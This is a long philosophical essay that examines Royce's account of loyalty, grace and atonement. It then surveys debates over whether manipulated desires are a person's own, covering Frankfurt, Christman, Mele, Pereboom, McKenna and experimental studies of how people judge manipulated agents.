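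Royce's use of Augustine in the first lecture suggests that it need not. He counted Augustine among the supporters of autonomy because of the passage in the *Confessions* about people whom God made restless until they rest in him. Because the restlessness is the person's own, it gives her a reason to surrender that she can recognise as hers. A woman who had tried wealth, admiration and travel, and who found peace only in prayer, would have this reason even if she had no theory about where it came from.

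Royce accepts that a maker can intend a creature for a particular devotion, and form its will accordingly, while the devotion remains the creature's own. God's purpose explains why the creature is restless, but the restlessness justifies the surrender in the creature's own eyes. The devotion also does not begin automatically. Augustine spent years on his career and in another religion before he found out what he wanted, and Royce says that people recognise the divine will as right only "if enlightened".

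Royce's citation of Augustine is indirect evidence of what Royce himself believed, since he cites him only to support autonomy and is not defending his theology. Royce also doesn't consider a maker who gave people a longing for something worthless. Augustine didn't need to, because he took God to be the highest good, but nobody could say that of a human designer.

### A free will inside a larger one

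Royce's idea of God differs somewhat from Augustine's. In an essay on the Book of Job, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that an external creator who allowed suffering like Job's would have to be cruel or helpless. He thought instead that God is not separate from the world and that people's lives are parts of God's life. Royce defended this view at length in *The World and the Individual*, the Gifford Lectures he gave at Aberdeen in 1899 and 1900.

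In *Universality and Unity*, from the Gifford Lectures, Royce starts from the claim that whatever exists is known to some mind. He thought that if things were wholly independent of thought, nobody's thoughts could be about them. If there are many minds, whether they are closely related or quite separate is a fact about them, so some mind must know it. Royce concludes that a single mind knows and includes all the others, and that even their separateness exists only because this mind observes it.

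Anyone who thinks a stone on the sea bed could exist without anybody knowing about it will reject the starting claim. The conclusion is also doubtful, because Clara can know that her father and brother disagree without containing either of them.

Royce saw that the conclusion seemed to threaten moral freedom, which requires people to be independent enough of one another for their choices to matter. In the Gifford Lectures' *The Place of the Self in Being*, he concedes that a person gets her temperament from her ancestors and her training from society, and that she shares her opinions with her neighbours. He also concedes that a psychologist would be right to look for the causes of everything describable about her, and would never find a deed that free will alone explained. But Royce says that she derives everything from elsewhere except her uniqueness, by which he means her own way of seeing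 her place in the whole and acting on it. He writes, "This your own way of expressing God's will is not derived. It is yourself."

Clara, for example, got her quick tongue from her mother, her head for figures from the bakery's accounts, and most of her ideas about nursing from the ward sister. On Royce's account this doesn't make her unfree, because nobody gave her the particular life in which she uses them all.

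Royce also thinks that Clara's freedom is compatible with God's purpose. That purpose, as he understands it, is to have exactly this world, which needs each of its lives to be the one it is. What Clara wants, when she fully understands it, is therefore part of God's will, not something that God's will overrides from outside. The divine spirit compels her only in the sense that it "compels you to be an individual, and to be free". Royce calls the self "not an independent, but still a Free Will".

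Royce thought complete independence would be worse. If a self were complete without God or other people, it would have no reason to recognise any duty to them, and he thought the more extreme believers in such selves tend to become moral anarchists.

Uniqueness alone cannot make anyone free, since every pebble on a beach has its own place and no pebble is free. Royce agrees that every fragment of the world is unique, but he adds that people are aware of their place. Clara knows that she has a place in one world and means to fill it. This frees her from an outside master, but it doesn't show that she could have done anything else. Royce comes closer to showing this in his next lecture, where he says that people sin by choosing to stop attending to a duty they already recognise.

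Royce also speculated about how new selves begin. Under what he called a "wholly tentative hypothesis", they arise inside larger minds, perhaps the mind of the human race, the way a person tries out a variation on something she already does. A child's characteristics lie between those of its parents, much as an imitation lies between the imitator's old habits and the model's. New selves that do not fit the larger mind's habits die out. But a self that survives and becomes aware of its relation to God no longer exists only for the purpose that produced it.

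The hypothesis rests on little more than analogies of this kind, but it does show that Royce saw no contradiction in a person beginning as somebody else's experiment and ending with purposes of her own. He thought this depended on what she came to understand about herself.

### James's moral holiday

William James, Royce's friend and neighbour, thought that this picture of the world took the urgency out of moral life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that if the Absolute already reconciles all errors and sorrows, finite people are not ultimately responsible for what they do and might as well take a lifelong "moral holiday". If Clara believes that God's purpose will be fulfilled in any case, she may wonder why she should make any effort.

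Royce replied at the end of the 1908 book that the life of the world is complete only because it includes everything people do, past, present and future, so Clara cannot leave the work to it. He denied that it is complete first and that people then have to copy its perfections. "If my deed were not done, the world-life would miss my deed," he wrote. He admitted that the cause might triumph without her, but it would not triumph as hers. He supported this with Tennyson's line "Our wills are ours to make them thine", which implies that people have wills of their own to give.

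This is a good answer to the idea of a holiday. An alto cannot stop singing on the grounds that the performance is going to be splendid, because her singing is part of what would make it so. It is harder to see how the life of the world could lack anything. If Clara had stayed at the office, the whole would have included a bored clerk instead of a good nurse, and it would have been just as complete, since it includes whatever happens. Royce makes the difficulty worse when he says that people who sincerely seek the truth and fail cannot fall out of the unity of the world, and that every loyal failure is "still a sort of success". That may comfort someone who has done her best, but it gives her less reason to care which of two sincere courses she takes.

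### Royce's last definition of loyalty

In the eighth lecture, Royce replaces his preliminary definition with a final one, in which loyalty is "the will to manifest, so far as is possible, the Eternal" in the acts of an individual self. He uses "the Eternal" to mean the conscious, superhuman unity of all life. For listeners who doubt his metaphysics, he borrows a phrase from James and calls loyalty "the Will to Believe in something eternal" and the expression of that belief in practical life.

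Royce thought the first definition needed this completion because loyal people believe their cause has a worth that none of them could fully confirm from their own experience. He argues that either this belief is an illusion or the cause and its worth are real in some larger experience. A sceptic could reply that loyal people need much less, since a school can deserve its teachers' devotion even if no mind experiences the school as a whole.

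In one way the new definition puts more weight on the will, which Royce now mentions first. But he also says that many loyal people express the eternal without knowing it, and that even a bad cause is at worst a person's way of interpreting the true one. A letter carrier devoted to his round therefore serves the unity of all life, even if he has never thought about it. He has certainly assented to the round, but Royce also credits him with "at least an unconscious devotion" to the eternal cause, and it is doubtful whether anyone can assent to something unconsciously.

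Later in the lecture, Royce returns to the language of grace. He says that a cause worthy of lifelong service is too good for the present world to express fully, and that the old theology meant this when it called human beings lost. "Loyalty means a transformation of our nature," he concludes. He doesn't explain there how lost people could transform themselves.

### Why effort cannot produce the love of a community

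Royce turned to that question after James died in August 1910 and his own eldest son, Christopher, died of typhoid a month later. Christopher's parents had committed him to a mental hospital in 1908. In *The Sources of Religious Insight* (1912), Royce wrote that the central claim of every religion is that people need saving. He meant that life has one aim that matters more than all others, and that people as they naturally are will probably miss it without guidance from a superhuman source.

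In *The Problem of Christianity*, Royce (1913) explained why people cannot save themselves by trying harder. He drew on Romans 7, where Paul says that he would not have known sin but for the law, and took this to be true of all moral training. People become conscious of their own conduct when others criticise it. Their self-will, which Royce had already traced to social training, grows with that consciousness, so they resent the rules they have learned to obey.

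Suppose Edith, a new probationer on Clara's ward, notices that the other nurses love the place and resolves to love it too. She watches herself for signs of devotion and notices that she was irritable with a patient at six o'clock and that Clara wasn't. When the ward sister corrects her, she does better but minds her lapses more. The harder she tries to forget herself, the more she thinks about herself, and stricter supervision would make this worse.

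This was darker than his view of 1908, because Royce now thought that the more highly a society trains its members, the more divided they become. He therefore thought that neither discipline nor a good resolution could free them.

Love for a community as if it were a person does free them, he thought. People cannot make themselves feel this love, so he called its arrival grace. Edith might catch it from Clara, or from an old porter who speaks of the hospital as other men speak of their wives. Royce saw a puzzle in how this love could ever begin, because a loyal community must awaken people's loyalty, but only loyal people can create such a community. As he read Paul, the early Christians solved it by believing that Christ had founded their community and that his spirit still lived in it.

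The account works only if a community can be loved in this way. According to Brown's *Josiah Royce Essay* (1999), Royce's biographer John Clendenning pointed out that Royce introduced the idea that a community is itself an individual only as "a fair working hypothesis", although the whole book rests on it. In Royce's view, the members of a community keep their separate identities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that they share a further life because they have in common a past that each counts as her own, or a future for which they all hope.

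Experience supports Royce up to a point, since people cannot feel love on demand, but they can do a good deal to bring it about. A man who finds his wife's family tiresome may decide to have Sunday lunch with them anyway, and after ten years he may find that he loves them. Royce could reply that the lunches only made him ready to receive love, as lying down helps a person fall asleep but does not put her to sleep. He had said in 1908 that people learn to give by giving, so he need not deny that practice helps. But time and tolerable company seem enough to explain the husband's love, without any superhuman help.

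### Treason and atonement

Royce thought that the worst thing a loyal person can do is betray the cause and the people who serve it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that only someone who has freely embraced a cause can be a traitor to it. A spy who joins a hospital to rob it is a thief but not a traitor in this sense, because he never embraced its cause.

Suppose instead that Mr Pell, the hospital's dispenser, has loved the hospital for fifteen years and then begins selling its morphine and filling the bottles with water. Patients lie in pain, and when the town finds out, people stop sending their sick there. Pell sees what he has done. He can serve his sentence and live blamelessly afterwards, but he will always be the man who watered the morphine. Royce calls this condition "the hell of the irrevocable".

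Royce found the usual Christian explanations of atonement useless to a man like Pell. Even if Pell is told that God was angry and that Jesus's death paid the penalty, he still has to live with himself. Forgiveness isn't enough either. Rankin (2022), in *The Problem of Christianity by Josiah Royce*, emphasises that Royce also wanted the community's trust restored.

Royce's solution was that someone loyal to the community must do a new deed, made possible by the betrayal, that leaves the world better than if the betrayal had never happened. Clara might open the drug cupboard and its records to the town and ask people to take turns checking them. If the townspeople came to care for the hospital as they never had before, Pell could see that his crime had led to some good as well as harm, and he might one day take a turn checking the cupboard himself.

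The patients who lay in pain might not agree that the world was better, and some betrayals, such as informing on a family who are then murdered, seem to leave nobody able to atone for them. Royce did not claim to prove that an atoning deed is always possible, but he thought a loyal community should postulate that it is and act on that postulate. He also refused to say that the evil had been for the best, and he held that griefs persist even in God's experience.

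This doctrine is kinder than Royce's of 1908, when he compared disloyalty to suicide and said little about what could be done for the traitor. It also gives the will a limited role. Grace awakened Pell's love for the hospital, but it cannot have compelled him, since he betrayed the hospital anyway. After the betrayal, he could not repair the damage by his own choice, because he needed Clara to act. He could still prevent a reconciliation by refusing to have anything more to do with the hospital.

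### Whether the later Royce still required choice

Near the end of *The Problem of Christianity*, Royce discussed the attitudes a will can take towards the world as a whole. Arthur Schopenhauer, the German pessimist, had offered the will to live, in which a person tries to get her own way, and resignation, in which she gives up wanting anything. Royce added loyalty as a third. Edith, for instance, could fight to have the ward run as she likes, stop caring how anyone runs it, or give her energy to work she shares with the others. In the last case she keeps a strong will but no longer wants things only for herself.

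Royce argued that only loyalty is correct and that the other attitudes refute themselves, a position he called "Absolute Voluntarism". The argument is clearest for resignation, since a person who resolves to want nothing has still resolved on something. It is less persuasive against the will to live, because a selfish man can admit that others have as much right to be selfish and remain selfish himself. Royce evidently still thought that a person has to take up some attitude and can take up the wrong one. In the second volume of *The Problem of Christianity* he praises Christianity for its "strenuousness of will", and for training people in the "freedom which loves both a wide outlook and a well-knit plan of action".

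Scholars have debated changes in Royce's metaphysics more than changes in his view of choice. Peter Fuss, whose 1965 book on Royce's moral philosophy Brown cites, believed that Royce had abandoned absolutism entirely by 1913. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a smaller change, in which Royce remained an idealist but replaced the Absolute Knower with an endless community of minds that interpret one another. Kaag (2009), in *American Interpretations of Hegel*, finds the later ideas already present in Royce's notes for a class he taught in 1889–90, which describe a self that appears to itself as "an interrelated community of selves".

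This disagreement affects one of the threats to choice. If Fuss is right, Royce no longer had to explain how a person could be free within a divine will that includes hers. If Kaag is right about the continuity, Royce may still have needed something like the explanation in the Gifford Lectures. Neither view settles whether a person whose love comes by grace has chosen it. On that question, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats free choice as part of Royce's account throughout, since it describes both the loyal person and the traitor as having freely embraced a cause.

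Royce's 1908 claim that loyalty is always also a choice is too strong for his later account of how loyalty begins. On that account, nobody could come to love a community by comparing several and picking one, because a person who is still comparing does not yet love any of them. She can accept the love when it comes, act on it, and later keep faith with it or betray it. The later work therefore reduces choice to consent at the start of a loyalty but keeps choice for everything afterwards. This is much closer to Royce's weaker phrase of 1908, that the loyal man at least approves his cause.

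It does not resolve the difficulty about the word "merely." If grace can awaken Edith's love, it may also make her glad to accept that love, and then her consent would be another effect of grace. Her later freedom to leave is some evidence that the consent was her own, since Pell had that freedom and used it. But she could have the same experience in a bad community. Royce distinguished communities of grace from "natural" ones that prey on outsiders, and people in a predatory sect also speak of a love that came from beyond them and changed their lives. He could tell the two apart by what each community does to other people's loyalties, but not by a convert's account of how her devotion began.

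## Whether the origin of a devotion decides if it is one's own

Edith's love for the hospital might come from something less exalted than grace. Suppose the matron cannot keep her probationers, so she slips a drug into Edith's tea that makes people love the place where they work and feel glad that they love it. Within a week Edith, who knows nothing about the drug, approves of the hospital as warmly as Clara does and works as hard. Royce accepted approval in place of choice, but he never said whether approval counts when someone else has caused it.

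Philosophers have argued over cases like this since the 1970s, mostly in the debate about free will. On the endorsement view, a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it on reflection, whatever produced it, so Edith's love would count as her own. On the historical view, she must also have acquired the desire in the right way, so the tea matters to whether her love is her own.

### Wanting to want something

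The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the endorsement view its best-known form in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He began with the fact that people have desires about their desires, as when a man wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, by Sider, lists Frankfurt's terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A person's will is the desire that makes her act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition.

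Frankfurt explained the idea with three kinds of drug addict. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his wish to stay clean to win. When the craving wins anyway, he can say that what moves him is "a force other than his own" (quoted from the essay on a Pomona College course page). The wanton addict has the same two desires and doesn't care which wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not stop if he tried, because he has made the craving his own.

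Edith after the tea is much like the willing addict. Chemistry produced her love, and she is pleased to have it.

But a second-order desire is not obviously more a person's own than a first-order one. It is only another desire, and she might have a third-order desire to be rid of it. Gary Watson suggested looking instead at what a person values. Frankfurt himself came to understand identification in terms of decisions, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. Royce could instead say that a desire is someone's own when it belongs to the plan by which she lives. T. M. Scanlon mentions a similar possibility in discussing Frankfurt, that desires may be truly ours because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires, and not because we adopted them freely.

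Royce and Frankfurt also mean slightly different things by approval. Royce's loyal person approves of a cause, whereas Frankfurt's person approves of her own desire. Someone can do one without the other. A curate may be certain that his parish deserves his devotion and yet despise himself for that devotion, because he suspects that he only likes to feel needed. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories of autonomy need to separate two forms of endorsement, because no single form accounts for people who are alienated from what is authentically theirs. Royce doesn't specify in his definition which kind of approval he means, but his talk of loving the cause and giving oneself to it willingly suggests that he expected both.

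### Why Frankfurt thought causes irrelevant

Frankfurt held that once a person identifies with what moves him, it makes no difference to his freedom how he came to do so. In a 1975 passage quoted in Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011), he defended this view against the case of a manipulator he called the "devil/neurologist". If the manipulator keeps adjusting his victim's mind from one moment to the next, the victim is not free. But if the manipulator gives the victim a stable character and then leaves him alone, Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that the victim may act freely and be morally responsible.

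So it would matter to Frankfurt whether the matron doses Edith once or every morning. If Edith needs another cup whenever her enthusiasm flags, the matron is controlling her. But if one cup was enough to make her devoted, and Edith has since met every tiresome patient and bad night with the character it left her, her devotion is as much her own as anyone's.

This distinction would appeal to Royce, who cared more about how people stay loyal to a cause than about how they find it. But relying on it alone has a strange result. A very skilful manipulator needs to interfere only once, so his victim would count as freer than the victim of a clumsy manipulator who has to keep interfering.

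### Caring that one cannot help

In his later work Frankfurt turned from desires to caring and love. He thought that people find limits in their own wills, which he called volitional necessities. Experimental Theology's *Toward Post-Cartesian Theology* (2007) quotes him as saying that what we care about is not always up to us and that "our will is not invariably subject to our will". A mother may find, for example, that she cannot give up her child, though she has reasons to and nobody would stop her. Unlike the unwilling addict, she does not want to be able to overcome this limit, and giving up the child would be a betrayal of herself.

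Frankfurt returned to the subject in his 2004 Tanner Lectures at Stanford, published as Frankfurt (2005) in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*. According to Stanford University Press's summary of the book, he holds that these necessities anchor people in the world and provide them with ends.

Royce left it unclear how loyal people who feel that they cannot do otherwise still consent to their cause. Frankfurt's solution is that an inability can be a person's own if she endorses it. To accept this, Royce would have to give up the power to withhold assent, which his account of choice seemed to need. Clara's brother would go on baking no matter what he learned about the flour, and on Frankfurt's view his devotion can still be his own if he is glad to be such a man, though the devotion may be a bad one.

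Frankfurt also argued that without such limits a person's decisions would be arbitrary and her will too empty to be autonomous. John Davenport, in *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, replies that norms can guide what people come to care about while leaving them able to care about something else. Royce's view is somewhere between the two. Like Frankfurt, he found nothing definite in an uncommitted will, but he thought that a cause gives people both something to care about and a standard to work by, as the hospital did for Clara.

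On Frankfurt's view, Royce's word "approves" can stand unchanged, because it describes the present state of a person's will, regardless of how that state came about.

### Christman's test

Many philosophers thought this too easy. In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun (1999) makes the standard objection that indoctrination may also have produced a person's higher-order desires. The matron's drug made Edith love the hospital and also made her glad that she loved it, so her gladness shows only that the drug worked.

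The American philosopher John Christman proposed a historical test in 1991, in "Autonomy and Personal History". It has three parts:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

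Whether Clara's devotion passes the test depends on how she would regard the process that led her to the hospital. She can think about the typhoid, the ward sister and the years of work without wanting to have stopped any of it. Edith would presumably have angrily refused the matron's tea. So only Clara's devotion passes, although the two women feel the same.

The test also draws a distinction Royce could not, between the judge who adopted the traditions of his office and the club member who has learned to be ashamed of questioning her club's history. Her shame inhibits self-reflection, so her calm acceptance of how she was brought in doesn't show that her devotion is her own.

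Christman's early version is too strict in some cases because it concerns the process that formed a trait, not the trait itself. Suppose a violinist's father locked him in a room every afternoon until he had practised. He would have resisted if he could, and he still thinks his father was cruel, but he has loved the violin for thirty years. It is hard to believe that this love is not his own. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman changed the test to whether the person, reflecting on the history of a trait, would feel so alienated from the trait itself that she could not accept it as part of her life story. The violinist can pass this test because he can condemn what his father did and still accept his love of the violin. Edith might also pass if she were furious about the tea and then decided that she wanted to be a nurse.

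### When the standards are planted too

Both versions depend on the person's own verdict, and the matron could manipulate that too. Suppose she uses a stronger drug that also convinces Edith that any means of bringing people to a good cause is justified. When Edith learns about the tea, she thanks the matron. She is not deceiving herself, since she knows exactly what happened. She reasons well and can think about it for as long as she likes, but she judges by a standard that the matron gave her.

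Christman might reply that the implanted standard distorts her reflection. But to say this he has to know which of her standards are really hers, which is the kind of thing the test was supposed to determine. If he asks whether she would have resisted the way she acquired the standard, she will answer by that same standard or by another whose origin is equally open to question.

He could judge the tea by the standards Edith held before she drank it. That gives the right answer here, but it would also rule out most real changes of heart. At seventeen, Clara would have been horrified by any process that ended with her taking orders from a ward sister. A small child's first standards all come from other people, and she has no earlier ones to judge them by.

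Hyun's own solution is that values are authentic only if their causal history is free of such things as coercion and manipulation, whatever the person thinks of them. Edith's gratitude therefore makes no difference. This closes the gap, but it needs an independent account of which influences are manipulative. The tea clearly is, but it is harder to say whether the influence of the founders of Royce's club is, or that of a mother who praises her son whenever he is kind.

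Applied to Royce, a historical test like Christman's would extend "approves" beyond the cause. The loyal person would also have to be able to learn how she came to approve of it and go on approving. This requirement is reasonable and would expose many frauds, because most manipulators have to hide what they do. But the stronger drug is a counterexample, so the requirement cannot be sufficient.

### Ann and Beth

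The American philosopher Alfred Mele gave the person's own verdict no role. His *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. She came to value this life on her own. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants more publications. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and then brainwashers who secretly give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete with them.

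The next morning Beth matches Ann in every respect that bears on her work. She examines her values, finds that they support a life of philosophy, and embraces that life wholeheartedly. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) points out, she wants to work and also wants to want to, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that endorsement is enough to make a person self-governing. If only a person's present state matters, Ann and Beth must be equally self-governing, but Mele thinks they are not.

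Mele attributes this to the brainwashers having bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. People ordinarily take up new values partly by weighing them, trying them out and resisting some, but Beth had no opportunity to do any of this, and she cannot now shake the new values off. Mele objects only to a history in which someone installs values by bypassing the person's ability to assess them. He does not require people to have created their values from nothing.

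The case seems terrible partly because the dean destroyed a way of life that the old Beth had thought about and loved, which would be a serious wrong even if he had given her something better. But that wrong doesn't settle whether her new devotion is her own. A sailor whom the navy kidnapped at eighteen may come to love the sea, and the love is his even though the navy wronged him. Mele can answer that the sailor got to know the sea before he loved it and used his own mind throughout, whereas Beth went to bed with one set of values and woke up with another.

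How long Beth has lived with the new values also matters. On the first morning, it seems natural to say that the dean has put somebody else's devotion into her. After twenty years, she has written books, trained students, turned down easier jobs and often asked herself whether it was worth it. Either nothing she does can ever make the devotion hers, or it can become hers and its origin decided only whether it was hers at first. Royce would surely be drawn to the second answer, since he thinks people become one self by living out a plan. A defender of Mele will say that Beth spent those twenty years judging by values the dean had chosen, so her reflection was never independent of him.

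Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, defends Frankfurt against such cases using Greg Egan's science-fiction story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Its hero loses all capacity for pleasure after treatment for a brain tumour. Doctors later fit him with an artificial network built from the tastes of thousands of dead people, and let him adjust how much he enjoys each thing. He has to make a life out of other people's preferences, and nobody has planned what that life will be. Everyone else is in much the same position, with tastes that come from genes and upbringing. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the problem is that the material is borrowed. It is less effective against Mele, who complains that the dean left Beth nothing to do with the material except approve of it.

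On Mele's view, approving of a cause makes it one's own only if the approval did not come about by bypassing one's judgement. The fascination Royce describes mostly meets this condition, because someone stirred by a cause can still examine it and turn away from it. Sudden grace is more doubtful. If Edith wakes one day loving the hospital, it would matter to Mele whether she had come to see something in it or had simply started to love it.

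### Ernie and the goddess

The dean overrode Beth's earlier self, but in *Free Will and Luck* (2006) Mele describes a case with no earlier self to override. A goddess, Diana, lives in a universe where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Because she knows all the facts and laws, she works out how to build a zygote, a fertilised egg, that will grow into a man who brings the event about. She puts the zygote into a woman, Mary, and leaves it alone. The child, Ernie, grows up with normal powers of thought and excellent self-control. Thirty years later he deliberates, decides that the act Diana planned is best, and does it.

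Mele uses Ernie to construct what he calls the zygote argument:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. There is no significant difference between Ernie's beginnings and those of an ordinary person in a universe where earlier events settle everything.
3. So nobody in such a universe acts freely or is responsible.

The conclusion contradicts compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes settle what they do. Mele doesn't commit himself to the conclusion, but he thinks compatibilists have to take the argument seriously.

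Its second step is strong. Suppose another child, in a nearby village, happens to develop from an identical zygote and has an identical upbringing. He and Ernie would think the same thoughts for the same reasons, so it is hard to say what Ernie lacks that the other man has.

That also makes the first step hard to accept, at least for anyone who thinks the other man is free. Diana did not bypass Ernie's judgement, because he had none until it developed in him, and he used it to reach his decision. Sripada believes that people do not feel a person is unfree when somebody else has created that person's whole mind without overwriting anything.

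A philosopher with Mele's worries about Beth could therefore consistently accept Ernie's devotion as his own, because Ernie came to approve of what he does through the only judgement he ever had. It is still uncomfortable that Diana meant him to approve. Royce had already accepted a similar intention in Augustine's God, but Diana, unlike that God, may want anything.

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom, another American philosopher, thinks that Beth, Ernie and ordinary people all stand or fall together. He argues for this with four versions of one murder. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He has no irresistible desire, he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and he would have decided differently if his selfish reasons had been different in some ways. What varies is the cause:

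1. Neuroscientists interfere with Plum's brain directly, so that he reasons selfishly at the time.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and have not touched him since.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously, when he was too young to resist, to reason in this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where past events and the laws of nature settle everything he does.

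Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first case. In the second, the neuroscientists do their work earlier, but a delay of thirty years hardly seems to make Plum responsible. The third case replaces the neuroscientists with parents and neighbours, and the fourth replaces them with nature. If no step introduces a relevant difference, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. Pereboom says the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility in all four cases is that factors beyond his control settled his decision. He means responsibility in the sense of deserving blame or praise simply for what one did.

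The third case closely resembles Royce's account of how people get their first plans of life. It also shows why Pereboom's argument matters less to Royce than one might expect. Scanlon distinguishes what makes a person responsible for an attitude from what makes the attitude truly his. The two go together for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but they need not always. Even if Pereboom is right that Plum doesn't deserve blame, Plum's selfishness might still be his own character in a way that the addict's craving is not. Likewise, a woman might deserve no credit for her devotion to the sick, because anyone with her mother would have had it, but it would still be the purpose of her life.

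### Two ways of answering Pereboom

Many compatibilists answer Pereboom by looking for a difference between the cases. John Martin Fischer finds one between the first two, as Pereboom reports in his *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*. Fischer thinks that Plum is not responsible when someone interferes directly, because Plum has not made the process behind his decision his own. Plum can be responsible when the interference is only a design at the start of his life. Buckareff goes further in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. He argues that a process in which someone else directly manipulates Plum is not an exercise of Plum's agency at all, because another agent's activity helps produce the behaviour.

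Pereboom has revised his first case with such worries in mind. The neuroscientists now only strengthen Plum's selfish tendency while he is thinking about killing White. Pereboom compares this to a disgusting smell, which may change what a person decides, though the person still makes the decision.

Michael McKenna instead grants, in *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2008), that the four cases may be alike in every way that matters, but he denies that Plum must be innocent in all of them. Pereboom begins with the neuroscientists and carries the reader's reaction forward to ordinary life, while McKenna begins with ordinary life. The two sides disagree about whether an ordinary Plum is responsible, so nobody may assume at the start that he isn't. If that question is open, and nothing relevant changes as one moves back through the cases, it is still open in the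 neuroscientists' case. McKenna makes this argument with a series of six cases. *In Defense of the Four-Case Manipulation Argument for Hard Incompatibilism* (2011), a thesis on Pereboom's side, describes the intended result as a stalemate.

Pereboom answers that people who are undecided about responsibility in ordinary life may learn something from the manipulation cases, which bring hidden causes into view. That is fair, but what readers learn depends on how vividly they imagine Plum. A reader who pictures a puppet will acquit him, while one who imagines his whole life, including his reasons and his pleasure in getting away with things, may not.

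McKenna's reply is the closest to Royce's own thinking in the Gifford Lectures, where a will can be free even though a person's traits have causes. If McKenna is right, "approves" needs no clause about origins, because a bad origin matters only when it leaves someone unable to reflect, judge and govern herself. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna 2012) examines how well compatibilism can do without any historical condition. McKenna accepts that Beth, the morning after, may be as responsible as Ann, which is the consequence most people find hardest to accept.

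### What people say about manipulated agents

All of these arguments appeal at some point to readers' intuitions about a case, so it helps to know the intuitions of people who have no theory to defend. Sripada gave 240 people, recruited online, a story about a man named Bill who kills Mrs White after calm thought and wholeheartedly endorses having done it. Half read that Dr Z had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and scripted his upbringing so that he would hate her and want her dead. The other half read that Dr Z had planned to do this, but another family adopted Bill first and he came to hate Mrs White by chance.

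Among those who read about the unused plan, 91 per cent agreed that Bill killed Mrs White of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent of those who read that Dr Z had carried out the plan. Sripada also asked whether Bill had acted on false or restricted information, and whether the killing went against the person he really was deep down. Once Sripada took the answers to these questions into account, Dr Z's intervention made no further difference to whether people thought Bill had acted freely.

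He then gave another 120 people the version in which Dr Z succeeds, adding a paragraph to explain that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and was an ordinary person whose values happened to permit killing her. This time 66 per cent agreed that he acted of his own free will. Sripada concluded that people object to manipulation because they suppose it damages the victim's mind, as compatibilists say, and not because somebody else is the ultimate source of his values.

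The conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. People answered all the questions about the same story, so deciding that Bill was unfree may have led some of them to say that the real Bill did not want to kill. The 66 per cent figure is also still well below 91 per cent.

His results matter more for Royce than for the debate about blame. In the case where Dr Z had shaped Bill, on average only 38 per cent agreed with the statements that the killing went against Bill's real self. The rest disagreed or were neutral. Many people, it seems, thought Bill was unfree without thinking that the desire belonged to someone else, which is the distinction Scanlon drew.

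Murray and Lombrozo (2016), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to find out which features of manipulation make people attribute less free will and responsibility to the person manipulated. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using six stories that they altered one detail at a time. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up, the table tips over, and a man named Cedric falls and dies. Participants rated each character's free will, moral responsibility, blame and causal role on a scale from one to seven, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

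The businessman's rating did not differ significantly depending on whether a person or a pigeon started the chain of events, or whether the tourist foresaw what the businessman would do. The rating fell by about half a point if the tourist intended the businessman's action, or intended the death as well. What Murray and Lombrozo call bypassing had the largest effect. In one version the tourist drops a nut, knowing that the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded. In the other he drops a pill that makes the businessman want to kill. When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, his average rating was 5.42 with the nut and 3.63 with the pill. The average rating of a character who intended the death was below the middle of the scale only in the experiments with bypassing.

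This looks like support for Mele, since the pill does to the businessman roughly what the brainwashers did to Beth. It also suggests that people do not much mind when someone arranges the circumstances of another person's decision. Murray and Lombrozo think it weakens arguments like Pereboom's, because ordinary causes work through people's thinking and do not bypass it. However, Pereboom's second and third cases lie between the nut and the pill. Murray and Lombrozo mention a 2013 study in which Adam Feltz asked people about all four cases and found significantly different judgements about each.

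Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, report three experiments in which a substantial number of people did not hold agents responsible if those agents had been manipulated in the past. They conclude that ordinary thinking about responsibility is historical to some extent, contrary to what earlier research had indicated. People evidently disagree about this, as philosophers do, and an average can hide two groups with opposite views.

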